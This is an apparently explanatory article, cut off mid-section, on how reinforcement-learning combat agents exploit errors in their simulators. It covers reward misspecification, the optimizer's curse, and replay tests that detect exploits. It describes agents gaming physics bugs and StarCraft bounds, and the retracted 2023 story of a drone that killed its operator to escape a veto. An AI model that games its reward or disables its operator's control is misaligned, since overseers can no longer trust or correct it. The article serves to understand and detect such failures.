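# Simulator errors and exploitable behaviour in military AI training

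## Training military AI in simulation and where simulators depart from reality

Military AI agents are programs that choose actions for aircraft, drones and other weapons, with or without close human supervision. Many are trained by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method in which the program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to raise that reward. This produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions based on what the agent observes. Most of this training happens in simulators.

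Every simulator differs from reality somewhere, and any such difference is called a fidelity gap (or, in robotics, the reality gap). Often the gap only makes a policy work less well on a real aircraft than it did in simulation. But an agent can also learn during training to exploit a simulator error, winning simulated fights by a method that would fail against real physics, missiles or enemies.

### Why combat agents learn in simulators

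Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026), in *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, trained agents to fly simulated F-16s in software that a Brazilian Air Force institute built. They note that training data from real aircraft are scarce, costly to gather and often classified, which are the usual reasons for starting in simulation.

Training these agents in real aircraft would have been impractical. The paper reports that one training run took 500,000 steps and that the agent held each choice of heading and speed for about five seconds. If every step is one such choice, a run amounts to nearly 700 flying hours for each of the four aircraft in the fight. The experiment needed 40 runs to test four learning algorithms in two set-ups, five times each. The Department of Defense's *FY 2024 Reimbursable Rates* put an hour in an F-16C at $14,958 for other users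 within the department (an F-22A cost $54,470). At the F-16C rate, flying all 40 runs would have cost about $1.7 billion. It would also have destroyed many aircraft, because a training fight ends when one of the four is destroyed, unless a higher-priority routine such as collision avoidance takes over first. In simulation, the slowest of the four algorithms finished a run in about seven hours.

Simulators also run faster than real time. *BVR Sim* (Sun and Tan, 2026) presents an open-source air-combat simulator that simulates 104 seconds of one-against-one combat per second of computing on a desktop processor. At that rate, a day of computing produces more than three months of combat. With ten aircraft a side, the simulator covers only about 22 seconds of combat per second. Agents can also move to real aircraft quickly. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, announced in *ACE Program's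 AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) that AI agents had gone from flying simulated F-16s to flying a real one in less than three years.

*A Study on the Challenges of Using Robotics Simulators for Testing* (Afzal, Katz and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 82 robotics developers. All of them had used a simulator, but 28 had decided against simulation for at least one project, and 15 of those 28 said that it was not realistic or accurate enough. One developer had left out a model of the tyres, so the simulated vehicle cornered unrealistically at higher speeds.

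### One pass through the training loop

In the Brazilian experiment, two blue F-16s face two red ones head-on at 25,000 feet, 20 to 60 nautical miles apart. At this range pilots fight with radar and missiles, which is called beyond-visual-range combat. In the simpler set-up, the policy controls only the blue leader, and rules written by experts control the other three aircraft.

The agent first observes. It receives a short list of numbers: for each pairing of a blue aircraft with a red one, and for the two blue aircraft, the distance between them, the difference in airspeed, and a comparison of how directly each points at the other. It then acts by choosing a heading and an airspeed, and the simulated F-16 follows that command for about five seconds while the other aircraft move too. The simulator now computes a reward. Its main term compares angles, and for one blue and one red aircraft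 it comes to

$$\frac{|\theta_{\text{red}}| - |\theta_{\text{blue}}|}{180^\circ}$$

where $\theta_{\text{blue}}$ is the angle between blue's nose and the direction of red, and $\theta_{\text{red}}$ is the same angle measured from red's nose. If blue points straight at red while red points directly away, the term equals 1. In a head-on pass it equals 0, and with red on blue's tail it equals −1. The simulator averages this over all blue-red pairs. A second term looks only at the nearest opponent and scales a favourable angle by the difference in airspeed, so that a good position without the speed to use it earns less.

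The last step in the training loop is to update the policy. Proximal policy optimisation, the algorithm that did best, used data from 16 simulations running in parallel. After every 128 steps in each simulation, it adjusted the policy's parameters to make choices with better-than-expected results more likely, and the loop began again with the slightly changed policy. Brazilian fighter pilots who watched recordings of the trained agents recognised mutual support and coordinated manoeuvres from their own training, although nobody had told the agents to cooperate.

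The simulator produces every number in this loop, including the reward. If the simulated F-16 turns faster than a real one can, the policy learns to rely on that turn, because training includes no measurements from a real F-16.

### From one aircraft to a whole mission

Combat simulators vary in their level of detail. Davis and Zeigler laid out the standard scheme for these levels in the late 1990s, in *Multi-resolution Modeling and Integrated Families of Models*.

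The engineering level covers a single weapon system or component, down to the physics of its parts, over seconds or less. It includes the flight dynamics model, the equations that compute how a simulated aircraft moves in response to its controls. A model with three degrees of freedom tracks only the aircraft's position and how that changes, whereas one with six also tracks yaw, pitch and roll. How well a radar detects an aircraft also depends on which way the aircraft faces, so a simulator needs all six degrees of freedom to compute detection properly. Engineering models leave out combat, including enemies and tactics.

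Engagement-level simulations model one or a few friendly aircraft fighting for seconds or minutes, and they output a figure such as the probability of a kill. Brawler, a long-established American example, models each aircraft's aerodynamics, fuel, missiles, radar and communications, among other things, according to DSIAC, a US defence information centre. Its pilots are simplified, with the user setting their doctrine, experience and beliefs about the enemy. Air-combat researchers mostly train their agents at this level, in simulators that combine a detailed flight model with a much simpler model of the battle. In BVR Sim, for instance, an open-source flight dynamics library called JSBSim advances each aircraft in steps of at most a fiftieth of a second, while the missile is modelled with a few equations for thrust, drag, gravity and turning limits. Sun and Tan compared two guidance laws for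 this missile in a single archived case. They describe the result as a sanity check and do not claim to have validated a weapon.

A mission-level simulator follows a force of many different platforms for minutes or hours and has to group some of them together. It often models some parts of the conflict in more detail than others. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy publication, warns that the US Air Force might have to combine high-resolution models of aircraft with approximate models of the adversary and of the other services. It adds that the military has little experience or data from large operations to base such simulations on. The next level up, the campaign level, covers days to weeks and may reduce an air force to sorties per day and kills per sortie.

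Lower levels supply numbers to higher ones, and errors in those numbers can carry over. Davis and Zeigler complain that figures such as kills per sortie too often have no documented basis. They also reject the obvious remedy of a single detailed model of everything, partly because nobody knows enough to build one.

### What can be wrong in a combat simulator

*Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) divides the reality gap into four parts: dynamics, observations, the distribution of situations, and the objective. Combat adds two more, weapon effects and opponents. Errors in simulating these have their own causes, mainly that the other side does not share its data, although both could be classed as dynamics.

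A dynamics gap is an error in how the simulated aircraft moves, caused by a wrong parameter or a missing mechanism. The Brazilian simulation holds altitude constant, so its F-16s cannot dive for speed or climb to give a missile more range. Dantas and colleagues therefore say their results do not support claims about three-dimensional combat. Where real hardware exists, engineers can look for such gaps by sending the same commands to the simulator and the machine and comparing the responses.

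Observation gaps are differences in what the agent perceives, such as noise, delay or missing data. In the harder Brazilian set-up, one policy flies both blue aircraft, and each receives the same picture of the whole scene. Two real fighters would have to assemble that picture from radars that sometimes lose their targets, and share it over a datalink that an enemy can jam. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements*, a programme page on learned long-range air combat, lists fully integrated sensors among the research problems that earlier work avoided.

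*Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) models a cannon's effects with a weapon engagement zone, a region around the firing aircraft in which the simulator counts the weapon as effective. A target in the zone has an 80% chance of being destroyed at each time step, so the cumulative chance is 96% after two steps and over 99% after three. Real cannon shells take time to arrive and can miss a target inside the zone. An agent trained in this simulator learns to get an enemy into the zone, a skill that resembles gunnery but is easier.

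Opponents are harder to simulate than aircraft because nobody can measure how an enemy pilot will respond to a tactic the enemy has not yet faced. The red aircraft in the Brazilian experiment follow fixed rules and never adapt. Dantas and colleagues warn that the policy may fit a predictable adversary too closely.

Every fight in the same experiment begins head-on at one altitude, so training leaves out situations such as starting with an enemy behind the agent. A policy can do well on average and still fail in such situations, which is why *Physical AI* recommends breaking test results down by condition.

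The last problem is how to measure success. The Brazilian reward is based on angle and speed and has no term for kills, though a term for the probability of a kill is listed as future work. The other published measures don't show who won either. A fight ends when anyone is destroyed, so a short one may be a quick victory or a quick defeat, and the experimenters read short episodes as decisive only because the reward was also high. Someone has to decide what counts as winning and check that the simulator counts it correctly, because better physics would not solve this problem.

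### Exploits, bad rewards and ordinary failure

In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected around 60 examples from AI research of behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They use "specification" to include the training environment as well as the reward, so exploiting a simulator bug also counts. They trace such cases to a failure of abstraction, in which the designers made a false assumption about the simulated world.

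For military training, it helps to divide specification gaming into reward misspecification and simulator exploits, because they need different repairs. Reward misspecification is a fault in what the designers reward. A simulator exploit is specification gaming in which the score depends on an error or omission in the simulator, so that correcting the error removes the gain. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *AI Finds A Way* and describe a case of each from a single benchmark built on the strategy game StarCraft II. The benchmark's designers rewarded damage to enemy units, and some agents learned to let enemies with regenerating shields recover so that they could damage them again. The game was working as intended, but the reward was wrong. After the designers closed that loophole, agents learned to exploit a gap in the training software by running out of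 the area in which it controlled them, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought competently on their behalf.

Exploiting a simulator error can be hard to distinguish from reward hacking. Dharna and colleagues remark that they would have classified the runaway agents as reward hacking if the designers had fixed the problem with a penalty instead of changing the boundary. This makes the label depend on which repair the designers happened to choose, which seems backwards. A better test is whether correcting the simulator would remove the gain if the reward stayed the same.

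A policy can also fail in reality through ordinary loss of performance, without having exploited the simulator. For example, a real aircraft might respond slightly more slowly than the simulated one, which puts the agent in a situation that training never covered. Its next choice is then worse, and the errors compound.

An agent trained on the cannon zone described earlier could win in simulation and lose in live flight for at least three reasons, which would look the same to observers on the ground. It may have learned to flick the zone across its target for a single time step, a simulator exploit that stops winning once the simulator models the flight of the shells. It may sit behind the enemy indefinitely because the reward favoured pointing at the target, in which case the reward is at fault, since a perfect simulator would have taught the same habit. Or it may aim as a good pilot would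 but arrive late because the real aircraft rolls more slowly than the simulated one.

A drop in performance between simulator and flight is weak evidence that an AI exploited a simulator error. To make a convincing case, investigators must identify the error, show that the behaviour depends on it, and show that the gain disappears when the error is corrected. *Physical AI* suggests a quick version of the last step for simulated robots, which is to replay successful runs with a smaller time step, tighter numerical tolerances or altered contact parameters, and discard any behaviour that no longer succeeds. The cases that follow, from game-playing programs to fighters, count as simulator exploits only if they meet all three conditions.

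A manoeuvre's strangeness also doesn't show that it is an exploit, because a manoeuvre that no pilot would fly may still be a good idea. When AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, it surprised human experts, but it was a good move.

### The "rogue drone" of 2023

The best-known story of a military agent gaming its objective fails the standard because the agent did not exist. In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society summit in Britain. According to the society's summary, Hamilton described a simulation in which a drone earned points for destroying surface-to-air missile sites, but a human operator could forbid a strike. In that account, the drone killed the operator and, when its trainers penalised that, destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

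The account spread widely, and Hamilton withdrew it. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes the society's notice of 2 June, in which Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the simulation was a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. "We've never run that experiment," Hamilton said, but maintained that the outcome was plausible. Navy Times' *Air Force official's musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) quotes Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek, who said on 2 June that the department "has not conducted any such AI-drone simulations". Full Fact could not check every simulation that the Air Force might have run, but found no evidence that the incident had happened as described.

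Even as a thought experiment, the story is about a badly chosen reward. The imagined drone doesn't exploit any error in the simulated physics, sensors or weapons, and it would have behaved the same way in a perfect simulator.

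## Why training finds a simulator's errors

Training compares policies by their simulated scores. Each score depends partly on how good the policy is and partly on how wrong the simulator is about it. Write $J(\pi)$ for the score that a policy $\pi$ would earn in reality, such as the share of fights it would win, and $\hat J(\pi)$ for its score in the simulator. Then

$$\hat J(\pi) = J(\pi) + \varepsilon(\pi)$$

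where the error $\varepsilon(\pi)$ is positive if the simulated score is too high. An update that raises $\hat J$ may have raised $J$, $\varepsilon$ or both. Nothing in the training loop separates them, because the loop never measures $J$.

Now suppose that training ends with $\hat\pi$, the policy with the highest simulated score, while some policy $\pi^*$ would do best in reality. Since $\hat J(\hat\pi)$ is at least as large as $\hat J(\pi^*)$, rearranging gives

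$$0 \le J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \varepsilon(\hat\pi) - \varepsilon(\pi^*)$$

So the winning policy's error is at least as large as the truly best policy's, and trusting the simulator can't lose more real performance than the difference between the two errors. If an error in the simulated missile adds 5 points to every tactic's win rate, the errors cancel and training still picks the right tactic, though its users will expect too much of it. If the missile is too good only when fired from one unusual angle, training will tend to favour that angle.

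### The optimizer's curse

Decision analysts know a statistical version of this problem. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, considered someone who estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option will on average be worth less than its estimate, because an option is more likely to be chosen if its estimate is too high. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a two-line proof. The result also follows from the inequality above, because the chosen option's error is never smaller than the error for $\pi^*$, which averages zero.

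The effect grows with the number of options. If all the options are equally good and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by an average of 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

If every air-combat tactic truly wins 50% of its fights, and the simulator's estimate for each one errs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the best of 10 tactics will appear to win about 58%, the best of 100 about 63%, and the best of 1,000 about 66%. A plot of the best score against the number of tactics tried would show steady progress, even though all the tactics are equally good.

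Scoring each tactic on 100 simulated fights produces a standard deviation of 5 points through luck alone. Running the top-scoring tactic in new fights corrects for this, and its score falls back to about 50%. But if the 5 points come from wrong physics, the error remains however many fights the simulator runs, and finding it requires a comparison with something outside the simulator.

The overestimate is largest when the tactics are equally good. Smith and Winkler also tried three options with different true values, but an error in their simulation made the resulting disappointment look too small, and they published new figures in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). For tactics with true win rates of 45%, 50% and 55%, and the same 5-point error, the corrected figures imply that the simulator picks the best tactic 73% of the time and overrates its choice by 2.7 points on average,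 compared with 1.1 points under the original figures. If the true win rates are 35%, 50% and 65%, the simulator picks the best tactic 98% of the time and the overestimate shrinks to about a third of a point. Selection by simulator therefore works well when real differences are large compared with the errors. It probably works less well late in training, when the remaining candidates are all competent and differ little.

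### Simulation optimisation bias

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought the same idea to robotics. They treat the physical parameters of a simulator, such as masses, friction and delays, as uncertain. Write $\xi$ for one set of those parameters, $\theta$ for the numbers that define a policy, and $J(\theta, \xi)$ for the policy's expected score under those parameters. Training uses $n$ randomly drawn sets and maximises the average score across them, $\hat J_n(\theta)$. The simulation optimisation bias is

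$$b = \mathbb{E}\left[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\right] - \max_\theta \mathbb{E}_\xi\left[J(\theta,\xi)\right] \ge 0$$

The first term is the score that the top-scoring policy earns in the simulators used to select it, averaged over possible draws of those simulators. The second is the average score that the best possible policy would earn across the whole range of parameters. The bias can't be negative, because the selected policy always scores at least as high on the drawn simulators as the best possible policy does, and the best possible policy's score on those simulators equals the second term on average.

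Users of the policy may lose more than $b$ if the chosen policy is also worse than the best possible one, because that shortfall adds to the loss. In the air-combat example, the tactics are equally good, so there is no shortfall and the whole gap of about 8, 13 and 16 points is bias.

Muratore and colleagues show that the expected bias never grows as training draws more parameter sets. In their toy example, a person being shot from a catapult on either Mars or Venus wants to fly as low as possible. After tuning the spring on 30 random draws of the planet, the person should still expect to fly about 0.9 metres higher than the simulation predicted.

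They then tested policies on two real machines, one balancing a ball on a tilting plate and the other balancing a pole on a cart. Policies trained on a single set of parameters solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they succeeded in only two trials with the plate and none with the cart. Policies trained on many sets, a method called domain randomisation, mostly worked. This is good evidence that tuning a policy to one faulty simulator is risky. It is weaker evidence of exploitation, because the experiment did not isolate an error that had helped the failed policies in simulation.

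The mathematics also assumes that reality resembles another simulator drawn from the same range. If every version of a combat simulator leaves out the flight time of cannon shells, drawing more versions will not correct the omission.

### A rare bug

Suppose that, besides errors of ordinary size, the simulator has a bug that one tactic in a thousand triggers. The bug adds 40 percentage points to the tactic's simulated win rate, so it appears to win 90% of its fights when it really wins 50%. If the search draws $N$ tactics at random, and each has a probability $p$ of triggering the bug, the chance that at least one triggers it is $1-(1-p)^N$.

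| Tactics tried | Apparent win rate of the best ordinary tactic | Chance that the search includes the bug |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 66% | 63% |
| 10,000 | 69% | over 99.9% |

Once the search has drawn a tactic that exploits the bug, it will almost certainly select that tactic, because a simulated win rate of 90% is far above anything the ordinary tactics reach. The search can even select a bad tactic this way. If a tactic really wins only 30% of its fights but the bug lifts that to about 70% in the simulator, it still beats the best of 1,000 ordinary tactics roughly three times in four. When it does, the search has done worse than picking a tactic at random.

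Reinforcement learning favours tactics that have already earned reward, which can make a bug easier or harder to find than it would be by random sampling. If briefly triggering the fault already earns some extra reward, each update makes the behaviour more common, and training can reach the full exploit after far fewer trials than the table suggests. If the fault gives extra reward only after a long and exact sequence of actions, training has nothing to reinforce until the agent completes that sequence by chance, which it may never do.

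Smith and Winkler propose correcting for the optimizer's curse with Bayesian statistics, which pull high estimates back towards what was expected beforehand. If true win rates vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the simulator's errors have the same standard deviation, the correction halves every tactic's lead over 50%. That would be about right for ordinary errors, but the buggy tactic would still come out at 70%, which is 20 points too high, because the correction doesn't allow for errors as large as 40 points. Ben-Haim questions where the necessary probabilities would come from. This is a serious objection for air combat, because estimating the size of a simulator's errors would take many real fights, and simulators are used largely to avoid those.

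### How small errors accumulate

Errors too small to notice in any single step can also matter over a whole fight. One way to measure them is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the simulator and reality give to any possible outcome of a step. Suppose that it never exceeds $e$. Imagine the simulated and real fights running side by side under the same policy, matched as closely as probability allows. In each step they stay together with probability at least $1-e$, so after $H$ steps they are still together with probability at least $(1-e)^H$. The two win probabilities can therefore differ by at most

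$$1-(1-e)^H \le He$$

A 300-second fight with 50 decisions a second has 15,000 steps. If $e$ exceeds 1/15,000, or about 0.007%, $He$ is greater than 1 and the bound is useless, because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. To guarantee that the simulated win rate is within 5 percentage points of the real one, $e$ would have to be at most about 1 in 300,000. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm such a small error in a model of a missile, let alone in a model of an enemy pilot.

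Researchers call such a result a simulation lemma, after one that Kearns and Singh published in 2002. *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) explains that the lemma is loose partly because the usual proof adds a fresh error at every step, even after the total reaches 100 percentage points, the largest possible difference between two probabilities. When $e$ is 1 in 1,000, for instance, $He$ is 15, or 1,500 percentage points. Lobel and Parr instead track how much the two probability distributions still overlap, as the left-hand side of the formula does, so the difference never exceeds 100 points. They also prove that their bound for total reward is the best possible.

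But even the best possible bound covers the worst case. In the paper's example of that case, one version of the world has a state that gives a reward forever, while in the other version each step in that state carries a small chance of moving permanently to a state with no reward. Every error in the example does harm that can't be undone. In a dogfight, by contrast, errors can partly offset each other, and a policy that observes its position 50 times a second can correct for many of them.

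Total variation is also a harsh measure of physical error. If a simulator with no randomness puts an aircraft one millimetre from where the real one would be, the total variation is 1, the same as for an error of 100 kilometres. For positions and speeds, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, often prefer measures that take distance into account. A useless bound therefore means only that small errors at each step don't by themselves guarantee a trustworthy win rate, not that the simulator is bad.

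### Why accuracy on recorded data is not enough

A version of the lemma in *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) uses the average error over the situations that the policy meets in the simulator, instead of the worst error anywhere. Engineers usually check a simulator against recordings, which gives the average error over the situations that earlier pilots or policies met. Training can make these two averages very different.

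Suppose a simulator is correct except in one situation, which makes up 1 in 10,000 of the recorded steps. Its average error on the recordings is then at most 0.01%. If the situation earns high reward in simulation, training may produce a policy that spends half its time there, and the average error for that policy could be up to 50%. Dann and colleagues account for this with a coverage constant, which multiplies the average error and grows as policies visit situations that are rare in the data. In this example, the constant would be at least 5,000.

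They argue that developers should choose a simulator by its largest error for any policy that might be trained in it:

$$\min_{\hat M} \max_\pi \left|V_\pi(M) - V_\pi(\hat M)\right|$$

where $M$ is reality, $\hat M$ is the simulator, and $V_\pi$ is the score of policy $\pi$ in each. Their method looks for situations in which the simulator predicts badly, collects more data there, and retrains the simulator. On a simulated pendulum this raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the most sensitive situations from 0.178 to 0.081. An ordinary accuracy check would have preferred the simulator with the larger errors where it mattered. ("Reality" in these experiments was another simulator, so that the true answer was available.)

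*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) gives a fuller example. Singh trained several neural networks to predict the next state of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot, using 200 seconds of recorded walking that contained no falls. Singh then trained walking policies inside these learned simulators and ran the policies in a separate physics model. The policies fell in all 80 test episodes, although at most 0.2% of episodes inside the learned simulators had ended in a fall. The failed policies had also moved 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the recorded data as a working policy did. Singh calls this model exploitation, which is plausible because a simulator trained without falls can reward a movement that would cause one. However, switching to the physics model replaced all of the learned simulators' errors at once, so the test doesn't show that the lack of falls in the data caused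 the failures.

Better short-range predictions did not reliably produce working policies. Singh took a released simulator that had produced walking policies and gave each of 18 copies some extra training on data from the physics model. All 18 predicted the robot's motion better than the original over one step and over eight, yet in 13 of them, most policies failed to walk properly. The study covers one robot and one gait, with no tests on real hardware, but it is a clear reason not to approve a simulator on short-range accuracy alone.

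### Correcting the error and running the policy again

Investigators can check whether a policy's gain depends on a suspected error by running the policy in the corrected simulator, without retraining it, and measuring how much its score drops. In the earlier example, the score of the tactic that exploits the bug would fall from 90% to 50%.

Part of a drop in win rate may occur because the correction made the task harder, so investigators should also test policies they don't suspect of exploiting the error. If ordinary tactics fall from 50% to 47% under the same correction, only 37 of the 40 points count as evidence of exploitation. A few hundred fights are enough to reveal a large exploit, but measuring a 3-point drop with a standard error of 1.5 points takes about 2,200 independent fights in each version of the simulator.

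Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a closely related test on simulated robot arms in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*. In one task, a robot places a can in a basket. The physics engine, PhysX, sometimes registers an overlap of about two centimetres between the can and the thin basket wall when the two are not touching. It then removes the overlap in a single step, which in one case threw the can out at 22 metres per second. Zhou and colleagues replayed recorded episodes exactly, except that they slowed the separation of the can and the wall around the moment of ejection.

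Across five tasks, 19 of one robot-control model's successes contained such an event, and 10 of them became failures on replay. Of 40 failures that contained one, 21 became successes. As a control, the researchers applied the same change to 133 episodes without the fault, and no outcome changed. The 10 lost successes depended on a simulator error, but nothing suggests that the model had learned to cause it, and the benchmark's own scripted demonstrations had the same fault. Losing a success on replay therefore shows that it depended on an error. To show that training selected for the behaviour, investigators need further evidence, such as whether it became more common as training went on.

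The same experiments show how a crude correction can mislead. When the researchers left the slower separation on for whole episodes, success on one task fell from 90% to 50%, although only 2 of its 20 episodes had contained the fault. Someone expecting an exploit might have taken the drop as proof of one. Fixing the actual cause, a threshold in the collision detection, raised the model's successes on the five tasks from 89 to 98 out of 100 and barely changed its results on 39 other tasks.

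Replaying recorded actions works less well for a dogfight, because the opponent responds differently once the physics changes, and the old actions soon make no sense. It is better to let the policy choose its actions again. Investigators should still keep the starting positions, random numbers and hardware the same where they can, since even rounding differences between processors can change how a fight unfolds.

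The test has other blind spots:

- It covers only errors that someone suspects and knows how to correct. Nobody can correct a simulated enemy missile without knowing how the real one behaves.
- If either of two errors is enough to win, correcting one of them leaves the score unchanged.
- A sound policy can fail the test. A gunner who has learned to aim with slightly wrong air resistance will miss after the correction, which is ordinary loss of performance. Retraining in the corrected simulator helps here, because good gunnery should recover with small adjustments, whereas an exploit should disappear.
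- Good tactics that the simulator underrates never appear, because training discarded them.

### Good tactics and successful transfer

The same search that finds errors also finds good tactics that humans have missed. If the true win rates of the 1,000 tactics in the earlier example varied around 50% with a standard deviation of 5 points, as much as the simulator's errors do, the winner would appear to win about 73% of its fights and would really win about 61%. Half of the apparent gain would be false, but the other half would be a real improvement of more than 11 points, so it would be a mistake to discard the tactic because its score was too high.

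Policies also transfer from imperfect simulators. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *How to Train your Quadrotor*, describe an earlier project in which only one of dozens of trained agents could control a real drone, although the agents had performed well in simulation. They kept that project's improved physical model of the drone but changed the reward, the information the agent received and the commands it practised on. Their agents transferred consistently and flew better than a well-tuned conventional controller. The researchers suspect that the old reward was too closely tuned to the simulator. If so, the new training method produced agents that could fly a real drone despite much the same simulator errors that had made most of the earlier agents fail.

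Theory also allows for this. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) proves that, under certain conditions on the range of simulators, the loss of a policy trained across that range grows more slowly than the length of the task. Singh's audit provides a practical example, in which the released simulator made many prediction errors but its two test policies still walked. They scored about 0.6, on a scale where standing still scored 0.07 and the original developers' policy scored 0.94.

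A simulator exploit requires a fidelity gap, but not every gap leads to an exploit. The policy must be able to reach the situation where the simulator is wrong, the error must raise its reward, and training must find the exploit before the policy settles into other behaviour. An error in the simulator's model of the air at 60,000 feet doesn't affect an agent that always fights at 25,000 feet. If the simulated aircraft turns more slowly than the real one, the agent may never learn what the real aircraft can do, but it can't win simulated fights with a turn the real aircraft can't make.

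## Game-playing agents that exploited their engines, and wargames won through the rules

Game researchers have documented simulator exploits better than anyone else because they can inspect the simulator's code, watch recordings of the games and rerun the training. *AI Finds A Way*, by Dharna and colleagues, collects 26 accounts of unexpected AI behaviour, including 16 new ones told by the researchers involved. The accounts are good evidence of how exploits come about, but not of how common they are, because people remember and pass on the surprising cases.

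### Surfing on boxes

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground with movable boxes and two ramps. Agents could push themselves around, grab an object, or lock it so the other team couldn't move it. At each step, the hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers received the opposite score. The seekers had to stand still for the first 40% of each game. Both teams learned by self-play, training against copies or earlier versions of the same agents.

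After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters out of boxes. After another 75 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and 10 million games later the hiders had learned to drag the ramps to the edge of the playground and lock them there. The researchers expected the contest to end at this point. But by 380 million games the seekers had learned to take a box to a locked ramp, climb the ramp onto the box, and ride the box across the playground to get into the shelter.

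Surfing worked because the command to move applied a force to the agent whether or not it was standing on the ground. An agent on top of a box could grab the box, push itself forward, and take the box along. A real person can't move a crate by standing on it and pulling, because the pull on the crate and the push of the person's feet cancel out. In the simulator, the force on the agent had no opposing force on the box. This meets the conditions for a simulator exploit. No experiment is needed to show that the gain depends on the error, because the box would not move without that force.

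Baker and colleagues left the flaw in place, and the hiders learned to lock every box before building their shelter. Teams of two hiders locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. The hiders' reward still kept falling, probably because small teams ran out of time to lock everything. Even a perfect defence would have left the error in the simulator and made it harder to notice, because the seekers would have stopped surfing. The hiders would also still have used their preparation time to guard against a physically impossible attack. Self-play in a combat simulator could lead agents to waste effort in the same way.

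The hiders exploited the playground too. Early versions had no boundary, so the hiders picked up a wall and ran away behind it forever. The researchers added boundary walls and a 10-point penalty for leaving the area. The hiders also found that if they pushed a ramp into a corner at a certain angle, the physics engine let it pass through the wall and out of the seekers' reach. Shorter time steps and thicker walls are the usual fixes for that kind of fault. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* notes that agents exploit an environment or its physics engine "quite often".

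Surfing and the vanishing ramps both came from flaws in the physics. The military counterpart of surfing would be a flight dynamics model in which aircraft lose no airspeed in hard turns. An agent could then out-turn every opponent with energy that a real aircraft would have lost. The ramp trick resembles a missile passing its target between two time steps. At a closing speed of 1,000 metres per second and 50 steps per second, the missile closes 20 metres in each step. If the simulator checks for a hit only at each step, it may fail to register one, and an evading agent might learn to make that happen.

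Surfing also took more than three times as many games to appear as ramp locking. Anyone inspecting the agents at 110 million games would have found nothing wrong, so a clean inspection partway through training is poor evidence of how agents will behave after a longer run.

### Handing the battle to the game's own AI

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced the StarCraft benchmark mentioned earlier. Two small armies fight, and a separate agent controls each unit on one side, seeing only what is near that unit. Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's developers, told Dharna and colleagues that the agents ran out of bounds in the first experiments without reward shaping (rewards for intermediate steps such as damaging an enemy). Foerster saw the rewards rising and assumed that the agents were learning to fight, until the team looked at the games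 and found that StarCraft's built-in AI was doing the fighting.

The flaw was in the software that connected the agents to the game. The reward measured what it should have, because the agents' side really was winning, and StarCraft's combat rules were sound. The developers changed the connection so that the built-in AI could no longer step in. The published benchmark also removes a smaller form of help. In the ordinary game, an idle unit fires back without orders when attacked. Samvelyan and colleagues gave the agents modified units that don't, so the agents have to learn to return fire. The enemy units kept the automatic response.

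Samvelyan and colleagues wrote that the built-in AI controlled the enemy units at its "very difficult" setting. *SMAClite* (2023), which introduced a simplified copy of the benchmark, reports testing this in three of the battles because the enemy units seemed too simple for that. Changing the difficulty setting while keeping the random numbers the same left the rewards identical to at least ten decimal places. After a further test with the built-in AI removed altogether, the paper concluded that it had never commanded the enemy units, which follow a single scripted order to advance towards a point and attack. If the same was true in Foerster's early experiments, leaving the area pitted a competent program against units following one fixed order, which would help to explain why it worked so well.

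Combat simulators contain many helper programs, including autopilots, collision avoidance and scripted wingmen. An agent might learn to dive at the ground because the automatic recovery pulls up harder than the agent's own controls allow. Or it might run for the edge of the exercise area because the simulator stops tracking enemy missiles there. Developers can catch the first trick with little effort by recording which program is flying the aircraft at every step and checking whether the wins depend on the helper. They can't detect it from a rising win rate, as Foerster's team found.

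### Monsters that never fired

In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent in a neural network's imitation of a scenario from the shooter Doom. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the agent has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100, or about a minute. An average of 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers first recorded 10,000 games of random play. One network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and a second learned to predict the next 64 numbers and whether the agent would die. The researchers then trained a small controller, with 1,088 parameters, entirely within this predicted version of the game.

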